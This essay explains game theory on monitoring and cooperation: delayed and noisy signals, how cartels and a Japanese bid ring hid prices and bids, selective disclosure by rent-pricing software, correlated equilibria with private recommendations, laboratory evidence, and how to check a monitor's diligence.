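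The firms can't solve the problem by promising to ignore daily prices until the end of the month. After a good start, each would produce more because a price war had become unlikely. After a bad start, each would want to cut output to prevent a war, but would also expect the other to make some of the cuts. Both firms would therefore overproduce from the beginning. By contrast, a single firm that controlled all the output would only benefit from being able to react to daily prices.

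Making the firms change their output less often helps collusion only up to a point. If they can rarely change it, a firm that cheats profits for a long time before the other can respond. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that collusion is most profitable when firms can change output at an intermediate frequency.

### Delays of uncertain length

A delay can help even when reports don't arrive in blocks. In *Reputation and Information Lag*, Obara and Bhaskar (2019) model a firm that is tempted to save money by making worse goods. Customers can't see its effort, and the quality of each good becomes public only after a delay. If the firm is patient enough, a constant delay of one period halves the loss from false alarms.

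If each report is equally likely to arrive immediately or two periods late, the average delay is still one period, but the cost falls by only 43%. The cost depends on the average wait until any report arrives, which is only 0.75 periods because a later report sometimes arrives before an earlier one. Obara and Bhaskar prove more generally that longer delays help a patient firm and more variable ones hurt it.

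When partners receive reports at different times, they may also disagree about whether to start a punishment. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, show how patient players can avoid this. If every report arrives within two months, Ada and Ben can let January's report affect only what they do in April, July and so on, and February's only what they do in May, August and so on. This splits their partnership into three separate ones, and in each they have the reports they need before they act. It preserves the cooperation possible without delays, but requires more patience because punishment comes later.

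### Why more accurate reports usually help

Ada and Ben would still benefit from more accurate reports. If cheating tripled the chance of a bad report instead of doubling it, they could each earn 12.5 without any delay. If reports never falsely suggested cheating, they could each earn the full 15.

Kandori (1992) proves a general version of this in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. If the signals become more informative in Blackwell's sense, the set of equilibrium payoffs expands, as long as players don't randomize their actions. Bergemann and Morris find the opposite for one-off games.

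Kandori's theorem is compatible with the benefits of delay because it concerns how accurate the reports are, not when they arrive. If Ada and Ben get a more accurate report at the end of each month, they can follow an agreement designed for a less accurate one by adding public randomness, such as a coin toss, to their response. With either report, they know everything the agreement depends on before they next act. By contrast, releasing part of a block early gives them evidence while they can still change the conduct that the rest of the block will measure.

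Cooperation also needs a minimum amount of information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that large groups can't cooperate if monitoring can carry far too little information per member relative to how heavily members discount the future.

### Tests that only one partner knows about

So far, Ada and Ben have responded only to public reports, but each also knows privately whether he or she cheated. In *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (2006), Kandori and Obara show that players can sometimes make better use of public signals by combining them with this knowledge. They call such plans private strategies.

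For example, suppose the chance of a bad report is 5% if both partners cooperate or only one cheats, and 50% if both cheat. No rule that depends only on the reports could keep both partners honest, because cheating alone doesn't change the chance of a bad report. But Ada can cheat in 1% of months, chosen at random, as a secret test. In those months, a bad report is ten times as likely if Ben cheats too. Ada sometimes responds to a bad report in a test month by withdrawing her cooperation for a while, and she ignores bad reports in all other months. Ben tests her in the same way.

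With suitable punishments, the risk that Ben is testing Ada when she cheats exactly offsets her gain from cheating, so she is willing to cooperate most of the time and test him occasionally. If the partners are patient enough, each earns about 14.3. In Kandori and Obara's equilibrium, as in this example, each player moves between two states, and each player's best choice doesn't depend on which state the other is in.

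These tests would be less useful if the signal reacted more strongly when only one partner cheated. If the chance of a bad report were 25% in that case, Ada's own cheating would often produce a bad report even when Ben was honest. The same scheme would then give each partner only 9.9. They could switch to an ordinary public rule, but that would give them at most 13.75.

In *Less is More*, Kandori and Obara (2003) construct a prisoner's dilemma with a public signal of players' hidden actions. As the signal becomes less sensitive to those actions, the set of equilibrium payoffs expands until players can get almost the full benefit of cooperation.

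Cooperation can also become harder when players learn more about what their opponents can observe. For instance, an employee who knows which days the manager will check has less reason to work on the other days. Kamada and Kominers (2010), in *Information can wreck cooperation*, give an example of this effect in which each player receives private signals.

### What people do in the laboratory

When people can see each other's actions, fast reactions help them cooperate. Evdokimov and Rahman cite an experiment by Friedman and Oprea in which players could respond almost instantly and the median cooperation rate was above 90%.

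Evdokimov and Rahman ran their own experiment with noisy signals. They recruited 248 students at the University of Minnesota and paired them anonymously for a series of matches. Participants could switch between cooperating and cheating at any time. They couldn't see their partner's choices, but they saw a line that was more likely to rise if both were cooperating. Some watched it move in real time, while others saw its movements only after each block of 100 rounds, which lasted 15 seconds. In some sessions, participants also told each other before each block how often they planned to cooperate and how they would respond to the signals.

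According to the theory, delay could have raised the payoff from 10 to more than 14.5. Instead, it lowered both cooperation and earnings:

| | Cooperation rate | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time signals | 56% | 9.9 |
| Delayed signals | 46% | 8.6 |
| Real-time signals and messages | 67% | 11.3 |
| Delayed signals and messages | 57% | 10.0 |

These estimates come from a statistical model that assumes delay has the same effect with and without messages. A pilot with 66 participants and different payoffs also found that delay reduced earnings. Participants cooperated about as much in a version with one-second rounds as in the fast version, so it seems unlikely that they simply lacked time to react.

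Evdokimov and Rahman suggest that delay made it harder for participants to learn what kind of person they were playing with. This problem doesn't arise in the theory, because in equilibrium each player already knows the other's plan. Strangers have to work out each other's plans, and frequent feedback may help them even if it is noisy. The success of the messages fits this explanation, since they let participants learn what their partners intended but didn't change the theoretical maximum.

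Most of the effect of delay came from pairs' choices in the first round, before anyone had seen a signal. Participants may have learned from earlier matches to expect less cooperation, or been reluctant to trust a partner they couldn't check on for 15 seconds. Either way, the result is weak evidence about how well a pair would do if they had already agreed on a rule for judging each block.

An older experiment by Cason and Khan found no significant difference in cooperation when people learned about each other's contributions late. But the reports in that experiment were perfectly accurate, so delaying them could not help by averaging out noise.

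People respond to the accuracy of signals as Kandori's theorem would suggest. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with five levels of noise, from none to so much that there was effectively no signal. Cooperation fell as noise increased. Participants cooperated less than the theoretical maximum when noise was low, but more than the maximum when noise was high, where the theory predicted no cooperation. With experience, they cooperated more under low noise and less under high noise.

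At all but one noise level, the strategy that best fitted participants' behaviour was to cooperate if the latest signal was above some threshold and cheat otherwise. The block scheme instead requires people to review a long record and punish only when all of it looks bad.

People may adjust to noise by being more forgiving. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect information about past actions with noisy public signals and noisy private ones. Participants sustained cooperation in all three cases, and they used more lenient strategies when signals were noisy, which offset some of the damage from the noise. If people already overlook many bad signals, delaying reports prevents fewer false alarms.

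*Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) tested the prediction that an intermediate reaction speed is best for collusion. Pairs of students ran competing firms and could change their output every period, every second period or every third. Cheating lowered the expected price by 1, but random shocks had a standard deviation of 1.3, so a single price was weak evidence of what the other firm had done. The average of two prices was better evidence, and a third would improve it further, but waiting for it would let a cheat profit for longer. Under the experiment's payoffs, collusion was an equilibrium only when firms could change output every second period.

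Without communication, participants cooperated 28% of the time in the fastest treatment, 24% in the intermediate one and 23% in the slowest, and these differences were not significant. When they could chat before each match, they colluded much more in every treatment, and significantly more often at the intermediate speed than at the other two. Reaction speed had the predicted effect once people could agree on a plan, but this effect was much smaller than that of being able to talk.

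## Why some cartels hide prices and bids from their own members

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high. Some cartels deliberately hid members' prices and sales from the other members. This can help sustain the agreement because a firm finds it harder to undercut a partner profitably without knowing the partner's prices and market. Economists have long argued that cartels need to see their members' prices and sales, since each member can usually profit by secretly undercutting the others. Members cooperate at their customers' expense, so the public may gain from information that breaks up the agreement.

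### Why cartels usually want to see prices

Hugo and Ines own rival firms. Filling an order costs each firm 60, and customers will pay up to 100. If both charge 100 and share one order a month equally, each earns an average of 20 a month. If Hugo secretly charges slightly less, he gets every order and earns almost 40 a month until Ines finds out. They then compete until neither makes a profit.

Let d again be the weight they put on the next month's profit. If Ines finds out after T months, Hugo stays honest if

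40 × (1 + d + … + dᵀ⁻¹) ≤ 20 × (1 + d + d² + …)

This simplifies to dᵀ ≥ ½. So d must be at least 0.5 if Ines finds out after one month, and at least 0.89 if she finds out after six. Slow detection therefore makes collusion harder. The economist George Stigler made this argument in 1964, and Kandori's theorem about public signals has a similar implication. US merger guidelines treat markets as more vulnerable to collusion when firms can quickly observe what their rivals do.

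### Firms that stay out of each other's markets

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, describe several European cartels that don't fit this argument. Makers of isostatic graphite passed a calculator around at their Italian meetings. Each representative secretly entered their own firm's sales, and everyone saw only the total. A copper tube cartel at first circulated a spreadsheet of each firm's deliveries, but later had a statistical bureau collect the figures and send back only totals, so each member could calculate its own market share but nobody else's. These cartels were plainly illegal, so a wish to comply with the law doesn't easily explain why they hid firm-level figures from their own members.

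Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that more information makes cheating easier to detect and helps a cartel's members set the most profitable prices, but also helps a member choose when and how to cheat. The last effect can outweigh the other two when firms divide the market and each sells only in its home region, where its costs are lowest.

Suppose Hugo and Ines have agreed to stay out of each other's regions. Ines has 10 customers a month. Strong and weak months are equally likely, and she charges each customer the most they will pay, which is 10 in a strong month and 6 in a weak one. Hugo could supply her customers at a cost of 2 each, but if she noticed him trying, he would lose future profits worth 60.

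If Hugo doesn't know whether the month is strong, he can charge just under 6, win all 10 customers and earn 40. Or he can charge just under 10, which earns 80 in strong months and nothing in others, for an average of 40. Either way he expects to gain less than the 60 he would lose, so he stays out. If he can see enough of Ines's sales and prices to recognize a strong month, he can wait for one and earn 80. Each kind of month then has its own incentive constraint, and the one for strong months fails because 80 is more than 60.

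Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under certain conditions, cartel members who observe each other more precisely need to be more patient to sustain full collusion. Each firm must always notice when another enters its home market. In the copper tube cartel, for example, national certification labels made foreign tubes easy to spot until at least 1995. Information about other markets must also not help a firm set its price at home, and the firms must know each other's costs so that they can punish a cheat as harshly as possible. A version of the result still holds when costs are completely hidden.

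Secrecy can backfire if firms don't always notice entry. Suppose Ines detects Hugo only when he wins her customers. He can then charge just under 10 without knowing what kind of month it is. Half the time he earns 80 and loses 60, and the rest of the time he neither gains nor loses, so he gains 10 on average.

Moderate transparency about sales and prices may be best here. With no monitoring, the threatened loss must be at least 80 to keep Hugo out. Perfect monitoring exposes every attempt but also lets him see which months are strong, so the loss must still be at least 80. If his information is right 75% of the time and Ines notices half of his failed attempts, a loss of about 69 is enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the best level of monitoring is lower when demand changes slowly, because old figures then reveal more about current conditions. They also find that when shared information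 about demand helps firms set their own prices, patient cartels benefit from sharing more of it than impatient ones do.

Secrecy can matter even if demand and costs never change. Suppose a firm has to charge a low price to keep a rival out of its market, but will do so only if it can charge a high price the next month. A rival that saw the low price would know a high one was coming and enter then. If an intermediary has the firm alternate between the two prices without telling the rival which months are which, the rival faces only a 50% chance of a high price and stays out. The proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, though Sugaya and Wolitzky say that a more complicated arrangement would widen this range.

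The evidence that real cartels hid figures for these reasons is weak. Of the four cartels that relied heavily on sharing only totals, three also divided up markets or customers, compared with 10 of the 20 others surveyed. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that this difference isn't statistically significant. Firms may also report their sales more willingly if rivals won't see the figures, although this matters less when a cartel can audit its members' books. Even so, the theory weakens a common defence against price-fixing charges. In MIT News' *Study offers new view of how cartels work*, Wolitzky says accused firms point out how little information they shared.

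### A bidding ring that hid the winning bid

Cartels also operate in public auctions where the lowest bidder wins the contract. The members choose a winner in advance, and the others deliberately bid too high.

Suppose a job costs any member 60, and the buyer will pay at most 100. If the chosen winner is known to be bidding 100, another member can bid just under 100 and gain almost 40. Now suppose the winner picks a secret bid at random, spread evenly from 80 to 100. A member who bids b in this range wins with probability (100 − b)/20, so the average gain is

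(b − 60) × (100 − b)/20

A cheater's expected gain is 15 from a bid of 90 and reaches its maximum of 20 at a bid of 80. Secrecy therefore halves the gain from cheating. It also lowers the winner's average bid from 100 to 90 and average profit from 40 to 30, so the ring should use it only when an open bid of 100 would provoke cheating.

Suppose a member who cheats will lose future contracts worth 20. An open bid can then be no higher than 80, which leaves the winner with a profit of 20, compared with an average of 30 from the secret bid. The ring can do better by having the winner bid 100 half the time and choosing the odds of lower bids so that every undercut gains exactly 20. The winner's average profit is then 33.9.

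The winner must also be willing to bid low. A winner who is supposed to bid 80 would rather bid 99, which would still beat the others. The ring therefore needs someone who knows the intended bid and can expose a winner who ignores it.

Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2026) developed this theory in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* to explain a ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori, where just over 20 small and medium-sized builders took turns winning contracts. In August 2006, the town invited five of them to bid for a public housing project. The reserve price, the most the town intended to pay, was 657 million yen, about 17 times the average for these firms' other contracts.

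Court rulings describe how the ring prevented cheating. After the town distributed the project plans, an employee of the builders' association collected them from every firm except the chosen winner, so that the others couldn't estimate their costs. The firms got them back the day before the auction. An organizer usually told members what to bid two days ahead, but this time he waited until the day of the auction, when he showed each of the other firms a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen. They bid between 705 and 723 million, without knowing that the winner was bidding 630 million.

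The Osaka District Court found that the organizers set the other bids above 700 million to make the winning bid hard to guess, which is the most direct evidence of their motive. The pattern of bids supports this, because the ring left a large gap between the two lowest bids only when the contract was unusually tempting, as the theory predicts. The gap was 11.4% of the reserve price in the housing auction, but it averaged 0.93% and never reached 4% in the ring's other auctions.

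Kawai and colleagues estimated what secrecy was worth by fitting their model to the reserve prices in 63 auctions. They assumed that nine firms took turns and that costs were 75% of the reserve price. In the model, hiding bids raises the ring's total expected profits by 56%, from 525 million to 820 million yen. If everyone had known the winning bid, the ring could have bid no more than about 545 million yen for the housing project without provoking cheating.

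These estimates depend heavily on one auction. We can't tell from a single bid whether the winner chose it at random, and the missing plans would have discouraged cheating even if the other firms had known the bid. The 56% also depends on how often very large contracts come up, since in the model secrecy makes no difference to contracts below 211 million yen. The fitted distribution implies about 5% of contracts exceed this, but only one of the 63 actual contracts did.

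### An algorithm that hides strong demand

When firms use the same pricing software, it may have information about their market that they lack. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study what such an algorithm should disclose to the firms to maximize their joint profits. In their main model, the firms sell identical goods and see each other's prices after each period. The algorithm observes current demand and sends every firm the same message about it.

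With n firms, cheating raises a firm's profit in one period from 1/n of the total to nearly all of it, but ends the collusion. If V is the average total profit in later periods, the firms can earn a total of Π in the current period only if

Π ≤ d × V / ((1 − d)(n − 1))

Cheating is most tempting when demand is strong. Suppose two firms have no costs, and customers buy s − p units at price p, where s is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12. A single seller would charge s/2. If d is 0.543 and both firms know s, they can charge this price when s is 8 or 10. When s is 12, a price of 6 would make undercutting too tempting, so they can charge only about 3. In 1986, Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner described such price cuts during booms.

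The algorithm can prevent the price cut by revealing s when it is 8 and otherwise disclosing only that it is 10 or 12. In the second case, the firms expect s to average 11 and charge 5.5. Undercutting this price gains a firm 15.1 on average, which equals the future profits it would lose. A firm that knew s was 12 would gain 17.9 by undercutting, so it would cheat.

| Demand (s) | Price if firms know demand | Price with selective disclosure |
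|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

Selective disclosure raises the firms' combined average profit from 22.6 to 25.5. It lowers consumer surplus, which is what the goods are worth to customers minus what they pay, from 20.4 to 13.1, so customers lose more than twice what the firms gain. When s is 10, customers pay more than a single seller would charge.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the most profitable policy in this model is always to disclose demand below some cutoff and hide it above. Prices under this policy are at least as high as under full disclosure at every level of demand. If the firms' products differ, hiding only a middle range of demand may be more profitable. A more accurate algorithm harms customers in examples like this one, where demand is uncertain, but helps them if the firms' costs are uncertain instead.

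They apply the model to RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage collects private data from its clients and through about 50,000 phone calls a month, but doesn't show landlords their competitors' details. It also makes its recommendations easier to accept than to reject. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords who used such software charged much lower rents than others during the financial crisis and slightly higher rents in other years. This fits an algorithm that is precise about weak demand and vague about strong demand, but ordinary forecasting software could also explain the lower rents if it helped landlords cut them sooner in a slump.

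Sugaya and Wolitzky have no direct evidence that RealPage withholds data to prevent undercutting. A landlord's employee told a client that RealPage withheld the data to avoid potential price collusion. Sugaya and Wolitzky's model leaves out competition from landlords who don't use the software. RealPage's clients account for only about 10% of US rentals, though they account for most apartments in some areas.

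The legal cases haven't settled these questions. A federal court has approved a settlement with renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right, according to the settlement's official website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). RealPage has also settled with the US Department of Justice, but a group of states is still pursuing its own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

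### When authorities publish prices

Authorities can try to make collusion fail by changing what firms learn. In Kumatori, the town helped the ring profit at taxpayers' expense by publishing every bid after each auction, which exposed members who cheated even if they lost. If the town had published only the winning bid and the winner's name, losing cheaters would have gone unnoticed. In the example with bids between 80 and 100, a member who bid 90 would win half the time, gaining 30 and losing future contracts worth 20, and would lose undetected the other half. Cheating would gain 5 on average, so the secret bid would no longer protect the ring. Kawai and colleagues prove that when members take turns winning, publishing only the winning bid removes the whole benefit of secrecy.

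Denmark tried the opposite policy with ready-mixed concrete. Manufacturers published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25–31%. In October 1993, the country's competition authority decided to publish the prices that customers actually paid at 18 plants, so that builders could find better deals. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices for the two grades of concrete covered rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%.

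The first figures came out in April 1994, and by July prices at four plants around the city of Aarhus had risen by 20–25%. At first, the plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30%, but the gap later narrowed to 2–4% and the largest discounts disappeared. The plants competed for the same builders, so the published figures let each firm see whether the others were still undercutting it.

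Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the price rise. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices had barely changed, and cement had become cheaper. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

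The study's price data start in January 1994, only three months before the authority published its first figures, and include no regions where it published nothing, so some other causes remain possible. Still, the timing and the local differences are good evidence that publication helped the sellers. The authority stopped publishing the prices in December 1996, after concluding that discounts had shrunk only because customers were paying more.

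## Recommendations that work only if each player sees their own

The organizer of the Kumatori ring told four builders what to bid and hid the winning bid from them. The same method can serve better purposes. A mediator is a trusted party that gives participants private recommendations or computes an outcome for them. In some games, a mediator can get every player a better result than they could reach on their own, as long as each learns only their own recommendation.

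### Two boats in one bay

Jun and Karin fish in the same bay for one season. Each can yield, by fishing lightly, or press, by fishing heavily:

| | Karin yields | Karin presses |
|---|---|---|
| Jun yields | 6 each | Jun 2, Karin 7 |
| Jun presses | Jun 7, Karin 2 | 0 each |

Economists call this game chicken, after a contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player wants to press if the other yields, and to yield if the other presses. Their total payoff is highest when both yield, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either player could get 7 by pressing instead.

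Without a mediator, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player presses and the other yields. In the third, each player independently yields with probability 2/3. Pressing then earns 7 × 2/3 on average, and yielding earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3. Both equal 14/3, or about 4.67, so neither player gains by switching.

Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than both pressing, with equal odds, and tells each player only their own action. If Jun expects Karin to obey, he reasons as follows:

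- If the mediator tells him to press, he knows that Karin will yield. Pressing earns him 7 and yielding would earn 6.
- If the mediator tells him to yield, Karin is equally likely to yield or press. Yielding earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and pressing would earn 7/2 = 3.5.

Jun therefore obeys in both cases, and so does Karin. Each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, which is more than 4.67.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses this game and this rule to illustrate correlated equilibrium, an idea he had introduced in 1974. Let p(a, c) be the chance that the mediator recommends a to a player and c to the other, and let u(a, c) be the player's payoff. The rule is a correlated equilibrium if, for each player, every recommendation a and every alternative b,

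Σ p(a, c) × (u(a, c) − u(b, c)) ≥ 0

The sum covers every action c the other player might take. It compares obeying a with switching to b, given only what a reveals about the other's recommendation.

Equal odds are not the best choice. Let each outcome in which one player presses have probability p, so that both yield with probability 1 − 2p. A player whom the mediator tells to yield will obey if

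6(1 − 2p) + 2p ≥ 7(1 − 2p)

This holds if p is at least 1/4. Each player's average payoff is 6(1 − 2p) + 7p + 2p = 6 − 3p, so the best rule sets p at 1/4, and each player gets 5.25 on average. Any chance of both pressing would lower that average. No mediator who only makes recommendations can get them 6 each, though programs that read each other's code could.

### When both players hear everything

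If the mediator announces both recommendations publicly, the mediator can no longer get both players to yield. If both are told to yield, Jun knows that Karin will yield if she obeys, so he would rather press and get 7. Karin reasons the same way.

The private recommendation worked because it left Jun unsure what Karin had been told to do. If he is told to yield, obeying leaves him 1 worse off than pressing if Karin yields too, and 2 better off if she presses. Under the best rule, the first case is twice as likely as the second, so the expected loss and gain cancel and he is willing to obey. The public announcement replaces this incentive constraint with a separate one for each case, and the one for mutual yielding fails, just as one of Ada and Ben's participation constraints failed when they learned how the coin had landed.

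After any public announcement, the players can only play one of the three equilibria they already had. If they choose at random which of them presses, each gets (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 on average. Choosing independently gives each of them 4.67, which is the best they can do on equal terms, so the mediator doesn't help them.

Public recommendations can still help. Consider a game in which each player gets 7 if both yield, while if only one yields, that player gets 3 and the other gets 9. A public coin toss to decide who yields would give each player 6 on average, compared with 5.4 from independent choices. The best private rule would give each player 6.43, so the coin toss would provide more than half of the mediator's benefit.

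Private recommendations can't improve every game. Forges and Ray (2024) note in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* that such recommendations can't make both players better off in a two-person zero-sum game. They also can't help firms that choose how much to produce if demand is linear and each firm has a constant cost per unit, because the only correlated equilibrium is the one the firms would reach by competing without recommendations.

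A leak to one player has a different effect from a public announcement. If the mediator uses the best rule but Jun can see both recommendations, he presses whenever Karin is told to yield. Karin still obeys, even if she knows about the leak, because pressing when he presses would give her 0. Jun's average payoff rises from 5.25 to 5.75, while hers falls to 3.25. Each player therefore has a reason to bribe the mediator, which is one motive for replacing the mediator with cryptography.

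### Telling each player no more than what to do

A mediator could send more elaborate messages than "yield" or "press", such as forecasts, reasons or hints about the other player. The economist Roger Myerson showed that in a one-off game, players can sustain any outcome they could reach with such messages even if the mediator tells each player only which action to take.

Suppose Jun would yield after either of two messages because yielding is his best choice in both cases. If the mediator replaces both messages with the single word "yield", Jun can't tell which one he would have received, but yielding is still his best choice. As with Ada and Ben before their coin toss, knowing less can also make him willing to follow the recommendation when one of the separate messages would have made him refuse.

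Economists call this result the revelation principle. It also covers players who start with private information and report it to the mediator, who uses all the reports to choose the recommendations. The rule must then give players a reason to report honestly as well as to follow their recommendations. Bergemann and Morris's outsider, who already knows the facts, works in a similar way.

The principle identifies what a mediator can achieve, but people might not cooperate with the mediator. If Karin ignores her recommendations, Jun has no reason to follow his, so ignoring the mediator is always an equilibrium too.

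### Agreeing before hearing the recommendation

Sometimes even a player's own recommendation is too much information. Forges and Ray describe a game by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial in which each player has three actions. In its only equilibrium, each player gets a payoff of 3, and a mediator who makes recommendations can't improve on that.

The players would do better with a rule that picked with equal probability among three outcomes: 3 for each player, 7 for the first and 2 for the second, or 2 for the first and 7 for the second. Each player would average 4. But a player could tell from the recommendation when they were due to receive 2, and could then get 4 by disobeying.

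Now suppose each player must accept or refuse the rule before hearing the recommendation, and can't disobey after accepting. If the other player has accepted, a player who refuses gets at most 2.67 on average, so both accept. Economists call this a coarse correlated equilibrium. As with Clara and Dan's insurance, the players must be able to bind themselves before they learn who will lose. In games with only two actions per player, such as chicken, committing early doesn't make any new outcomes possible.

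People may be reluctant to commit in this way. In an experiment by Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta, fewer than 10% of pairs accepted a similar arrangement, although about 70% of participants accepted a matching lottery when choosing alone. Forges and Ray suggest that players may have disliked a rule under which they didn't "win" in two of the three outcomes.

### Who monitors the monitor?

Secret instructions can also help an employer who relies on one person to monitor another. The monitor may save effort by reporting that all is well without checking. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that solves this problem even if only the monitor sees what a check reveals.

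An earlier version of *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) begins with a restaurant owner who hires an employee to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If she pays the same wage whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can claim to have found one without counting. Instead, she sometimes secretly takes money from the till and pays him only if his report matches what she did.

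The same approach works when the monitor is checking a person. Suppose Friday is a worker and Robinson is his monitor. Working costs Friday 1, and checking costs Robinson 1. The owner secretly tells Friday to work 90% of the time and to shirk 10% of the time. When she asks Robinson to check, she pays him as follows:

| Owner's instruction to Friday | Robinson reports "worked" | Robinson reports "shirked" |
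|---|---|---|
| Work | 1.11 | 0 |
| Shirk | 0 | 10 |

If Robinson checks and Friday has obeyed, Robinson always gives the right answer. He expects 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which leaves him with 1 after his effort. If he doesn't check, he also expects 1, whether he always reports "worked" (0.9 × 1.11) or always reports "shirked" (0.1 × 10). He is therefore willing to check, and slightly higher payments would make him strictly prefer it.

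The owner can secretly ask Robinson to check only one day in ten. She pays Friday 10 whenever she has told Friday to work and Robinson confirms that he did. Friday then expects to earn 1 from working, which covers his effort.

Robinson must not know what the owner told Friday, or he could give the right answer without looking. He would also know the answer if the owner told Friday to work every day. For a similar reason, Kandori and Obara's partners test each other by secretly cheating, but here the owner arranges the test and knows the correct answer.

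Asking Friday to shirk wastes some of his work. Rahman suggests the owner could avoid this by asking for a harmless change instead, such as a different colour of socks. Airport security agencies run a comparable test when they put images of bombs on baggage screeners' monitors, as do people who hire online workers to judge image quality and include some images whose quality they already know.

The contract seems to raise another question: who will check that the monitor follows the new instructions? Rahman answers that, in general, the employer need only deter departures that would change the reports. A shortcut that never changes what the reports reveal, whatever the workers do, is as useful as proper monitoring.

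The contract has two practical difficulties. First, rare tests require large rewards. If the owner tells Friday to shirk only 1% of the time, she must pay Robinson 100 for detecting it. Second, Friday can reveal his instructions to Robinson, so that neither has to make an effort. Rahman points out that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, but the contract doesn't rule out collusion.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers these difficulties together, in chains of monitors who each watch the next. If rewards and punishments are capped, and neighbours can make corrupt deals to avoid punishment, monitoring is impossible. The model assumes that the monitors have no ethical motives.

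### Do people follow private recommendations?

In a 2007 experiment, Cason and Sharma had people play a version of chicken with private recommendations. Obedient players would have averaged 31.1 points, compared with 20.4 in the equilibrium with independent choices. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports that participants followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned an amount between these two figures. They typically obeyed more often when playing against a computer that always obeyed, which suggests that they sometimes disobeyed because they doubted the other player would obey.

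Cason and Sharma's rule was both an equilibrium and profitable, so its success doesn't show which feature mattered. Duffy and Feltovich separated the two by testing four rules on 192 people, mainly students at the University of Pittsburgh. Participants played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. If both players yielded, each earned 7. If only one yielded, that player earned 3 and the one who pressed earned 9. If both pressed, neither earned anything.

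| Rule | Average payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Matches expected if players ignored them | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes with equal odds | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Coin toss over who presses | 6 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Both press 20% of the time, otherwise one does | 4.8 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Both yield 80% of the time, otherwise one presses | 6.8 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

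The last rule would have paid the most, but it is not a correlated equilibrium. A player told to yield knows there is an 8/9 chance that the other was told the same. Pressing would then earn 8 on average, and yielding only 6.6. Participants learned to ignore this rule, so they weren't simply obeying the experimenters.

The third rule is an equilibrium, but it gives players less than the 5.4 they can expect from choosing independently. Recommendations had little effect here too. Participants mainly followed advice that was both self-enforcing and better than having no mediator.

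They were also more likely to follow recommendations if doing so had paid off for them before. Under the first two rules, people who followed more recommendations tended to make more profitable choices. Under the other two, so many opponents disobeyed that following more recommendations made no clear difference to earnings.

These results don't show that private recommendations raise earnings. Participants averaged 5.39 without any recommendations, and the differences between the four rules were not statistically significant. The coin toss, under which each player can work out the other's recommendation, produced slightly higher earnings than the first rule, although theory predicts the reverse. The predicted advantage was only 0.33, so a modest amount of disobedience could easily hide it.

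Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of rule more directly in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, using payoffs that made them equally good. If both players yielded, each earned 14; if only one pressed, that player earned 17 and the other 11; if both pressed, each earned 2. Players who obeyed would average 14 under a coin toss that chose who pressed, and also under private recommendations that were equally likely to have both yield, the first press alone or the second press alone. Over 20 rounds, the 96 participants followed 78% of the coin toss's recommendations and 72% of the private ones, a difference that was not significant.

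Participants told to yield obeyed significantly more often under the coin toss (88% of the time) than under the private rule (75%). Bone and colleagues attribute this to how much a player would lose by disobeying. Under the coin toss, a player told to yield knows that the other has been told to press, so disobeying would lose 9. Under the private rule, disobeying loses 9 if the other presses but gains 3 if the other yields, an average loss of only 3. Not knowing what the other was told makes mutual yielding possible, but it also gives players less reason to obey.

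## Replacing the trusted mediator with cryptography

With private recommendations from a mediator, Jun and Karin can each average 5.25 from their fishing, but either might bribe the mediator to leak the other's recommendation. They would rather produce the recommendations themselves, with each learning only their own.

Ordinary conversation can't do this. If Jun draws the pair of actions, he sees Karin's, and if they toss a coin together, both see the result. When they finish talking, both know everything that was said, so they are no better off than after a public announcement and can't get more than 4.67 each if their payoffs are equal. The mathematician Imre Bárány proved this for two players with unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, Jun can send Karin an encrypted message containing information that she can't extract in any reasonable time.

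### Drawing a pair that nobody sees in full

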